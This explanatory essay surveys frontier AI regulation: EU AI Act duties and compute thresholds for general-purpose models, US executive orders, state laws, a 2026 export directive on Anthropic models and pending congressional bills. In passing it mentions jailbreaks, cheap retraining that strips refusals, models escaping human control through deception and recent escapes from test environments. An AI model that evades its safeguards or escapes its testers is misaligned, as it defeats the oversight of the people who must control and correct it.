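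In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for its own version of the AI Act, in which the duties in Article 28b no longer depended on a model's intended purpose. The article covered "foundation models", a term researchers use for models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Their developers would have had to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, bring in independent experts, and register each model in an EU database. These duties would have applied to models of any size, so a university releasing a modest research model would have needed much the same paperwork as OpenAI would for GPT-4.

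Gstrein and colleagues report that France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that resisted Parliament's approach in autumn 2023. France and Germany had young AI companies to protect. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session, and Parliament approved the final text the following March by 523 votes to 46.

### The two levels of the final act

The compromise gives every general-purpose model some light duties and gives the most advanced ones heavier duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists both sets. At the first level, a provider has to:

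- keep technical documents about the model for the authorities;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A provider that gives its model away under a true open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties. This exemption does not apply at the second level, where providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

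Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can designate others. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and it may learn this before training starts.

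The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these rules treat "most advanced" as a standard that rises as models improve. A provider could therefore argue that an ageing model no longer belongs in the group, even though it is as dangerous as it was at release. A rising standard makes sense if the aim is to watch for new dangers, but less sense if the aim is to control a fixed one, such as help with making a known virus. The computation threshold limits this problem because it stays the same until the Commission changes it, and a provider whose model exceeds it has to prove that the model should be exempt.

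A provider cannot get that exemption by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission still regards a model with good filters as risky and sees the filters as the provider doing its job, so safeguards don't reduce the provider's duties. That seems right, because people can easily retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

Thousands of companies take somebody else's model and train it further. If the EU's AI Act treated all of them as providers of new models, they would face excessive paperwork, but exempting them all would let a company transform a model without taking on any obligations for it.

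Older product law already had a test for altered goods. Under the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its "original performance, purpose or type". Purpose is not a useful test for a general-purpose model, so the Commission asks whether the change has significantly altered the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, it treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

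In the earlier example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, so the one-third threshold is 2 × 10^24. If the number of parameters stays the same, computation is proportional to the amount of text, so another company would exceed the threshold by training the model on more than about 3.3 trillion further tokens. Hardly anyone trains another company's model that much, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify.

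Many developers do not disclose how much computation they used to train their models. If a modifier does not know the amount and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a threshold in its place, which is 10^25 operations (set by the act) for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 (set by the Commission) for any other. The table applies this rule to the example and to a larger model.

| Operations | Model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
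|---|---|---|
| Used to train the original | 6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Limit for a modifier who knows or can estimate this | 2 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Limit for a modifier who cannot | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

For the smaller model, the limit falls by a factor of 60 if the number is unknown. A company could then become a provider after training on about 56 billion tokens, only because someone else had not published that number.

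The rule also treats the same change differently depending on who makes it. If the original provider does the work, everything after the start of the main training run counts as part of one model, however much computation it adds. If Anthropic doubled the training of one of its own models, the result would legally be the same model, but an outside company that did the same would have made a new one. This is quite a sensible way to decide who has to answer for a change, though it doesn't work as an account of what makes something the same thing. The original provider already has duties that cover the model for its whole life, while the outside company has none until the law gives it some. The US Supreme Court took a similarly practical approach to gun kits when it considered how much work it takes to finish one.

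A more serious weakness is that a modification can be dangerous even if it takes little compute. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens, and removing a model's refusals usually takes far less. On the 100-billion-parameter model, 300 million tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the limit. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the Commission could decide that a small modification had changed a model's systemic risk. But the Commission presents the figure as the test in its FAQ, and someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime is unlikely to submit documentation even if the law requires it.

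The original provider remains responsible for considering small, common modifications to its model. The Commission shifts duties to companies that make large modifications because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how those would affect the risk, which implies that it can be expected to foresee the smaller ones. A company that makes a large modification has to document only its own changes and new data, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case the modified model is presumed to have systemic risk too, and the company must notify the Commission and manage the risks itself.

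The guidelines explain how the Commission will enforce the act, but they do not bind courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the act.

### What the EU can enforce since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies that released models before the duties began have until August 2027 to make them comply.

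The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, sent providers its first formal questions on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) notes that a document headed "Simple request for information" was more complicated than its heading suggested. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

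A week before those powers began, on 27 July 2026, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it postpones the duties on many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The Commission's 2021 draft centred on those duties and had no rules for general-purpose models. The EU is now enforcing the rules it later added for those models, before the high-risk duties apply to companies that sell products such as hiring software.

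The Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model therefore answers to one authority for both. This moves the act a little closer to supervising companies and avoids some arguments about where a model ends and the system around it begins.

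### From a presidential order to state laws

President Joe Biden brought the term "dual-use" into American AI policy with an executive order in October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, and the European Commission later took the same position.

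The order required developers to tell the government about their training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to release a model. Until officials could write a better technical definition, these reports were due for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The largest version of the protein model ESM3, trained with about 10^24 operations, would have easily exceeded the lower threshold, whereas in the EU lawyers can still dispute whether ESM3 is general enough for the AI Act.

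President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it just as easily.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated AI models directly, and gave two main reasons. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Second, it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting or for important decisions, so it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

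Meeting the first of these objections would take a law that covers more models, and meeting the second would take a law about uses, so one bill could hardly have done both. ESM3 is evidence for Newsom's point about small models, but that is a reason to add a rule for small models rather than to leave large models without one.

A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It took effect in January 2026 and relies on disclosure. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify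 the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators had agreed to remove this ban and bring the act close to California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

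Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a wider consensus on requiring safety plans. That consensus is limited, because these states require a developer to explain how it judges whether a model is safe enough but leave the judgement to the developer.

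### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was disabling access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US government had ordered the company to suspend access for anyone who was not an American national. The government did not publish the order, so most of what outsiders knew came from Anthropic, which described it as an "export controls directive" that cited national security authorities.

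According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reports that users could jailbreak the models, meaning get round their safeguards. The company replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. The worry had some basis, because Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra filters, so anyone who could reliably defeat the filters would have much of what Anthropic was reserving for approved users. But that doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, or why it applied only to Anthropic.

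Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) works out the probable legal basis. News reports named Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, as the official who issued the order. His department's main power over dual-use exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act it can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for any activity that the department finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers call the result an "is-informed" letter. The process works in three steps:

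1. The department decides that a particular activity carries such a risk. The product does not have to be on the public control list.
2. It sends the company a letter, which it does not publish.
3. From then on, the company breaks the law if it carries on without a licence.

The department had used such letters fairly often to stop American companies selling chips and chip-making machines to particular buyers in China. Such a letter names a few customers and does not restrict sales to anyone else. The June order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, and Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented.

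The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic turned them off for everyone, and it probably had little choice. A company that sells access over the internet can usually tell which country a customer is in, but not the customer's nationality. When the government restricted encryption in the 1990s, Netscape could sell one browser at home and a weaker one abroad. Blocking foreign addresses would not have satisfied the June order, because it also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer in Chicago. Business customers would also have had to check the nationality of their staff, and perhaps of their users if they had built a product on the model.

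In terms of the earlier test, the order took all the benefit away from every user to stop a small share of them. That loss might be worth bearing for a short time if the danger were grave, but nobody outside the government could judge whether it was, because the government published neither its evidence nor what Anthropic would have to fix. Other developers could not tell whether their own models might face a similar order. An ordinary export list gives makers much clearer guidance. A maker of satellite-navigation receivers, for example, can read the speed limit and design a product that stays below it.

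Some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. The order also contradicted the administration's own policy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department had announced that it would scrap a Biden-era export rule on AI, saying it would have stifled innovation. Just Security offers a more innocent explanation for the method, which is that without a broader safety law, the department may have had nothing to use except one-off private orders.

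The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic then offered both models again. Anthropic could comply with the order easily because the models ran on its own servers, much as a broadcaster can disable a receiver that stays in contact with it. If Anthropic had released the parameters for download, the same order could have stopped the company from providing more downloads, but it could not have stopped people from using the copies they already had.

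### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. A draft published in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. As part of the same project, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

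*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares this proposal with two rivals that had appeared by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, is still a discussion draft. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

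| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy |
| **Testers** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| **Approach to release** | No binding federal safety standards, but power to block | Approval needed before release | Models must meet government standards; the commerce secretary can block release |

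MONITOR would create the kind of licence that Anderljung and colleagues were willing to consider in 2023. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put into law what the Trump administration is already doing. The administration's approach has changed considerably since Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

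SAFE goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would cover accidents like the recent escapes from test environments. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. A government testing centre could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources used to build them, and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. These rules apply to how a company works and have little to do with what its customers want a model for.

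SAFE would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. At the recent pace, developers would probably have replaced their leading models more than once by then.

None of the bills would override stricter state laws, although the June draft proposed doing so for three years. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and her Republican partner, Celeste Maloy, wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress, which the Democrats will control.

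### Countries without a leading developer

Most governments have to deal with AI models built elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 such jurisdictions as of the end of July 2026, counting the EU as one. They looked for rules in four areas: risk assessment, model testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had a binding rule requiring developers to test their models.

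Governments' prohibitions are nearly four times as likely to cover what a person does with an AI system as what the system can do. Some governments may have chosen this because they find the case for regulating uses convincing. Others may have had no alternative, since a country can punish a fraudster at home much more easily than it can inspect a laboratory in California. Four in five of the bodies responsible for these rules received their powers before general-purpose AI became an issue, and almost none of the bodies that test models can act on what they find.
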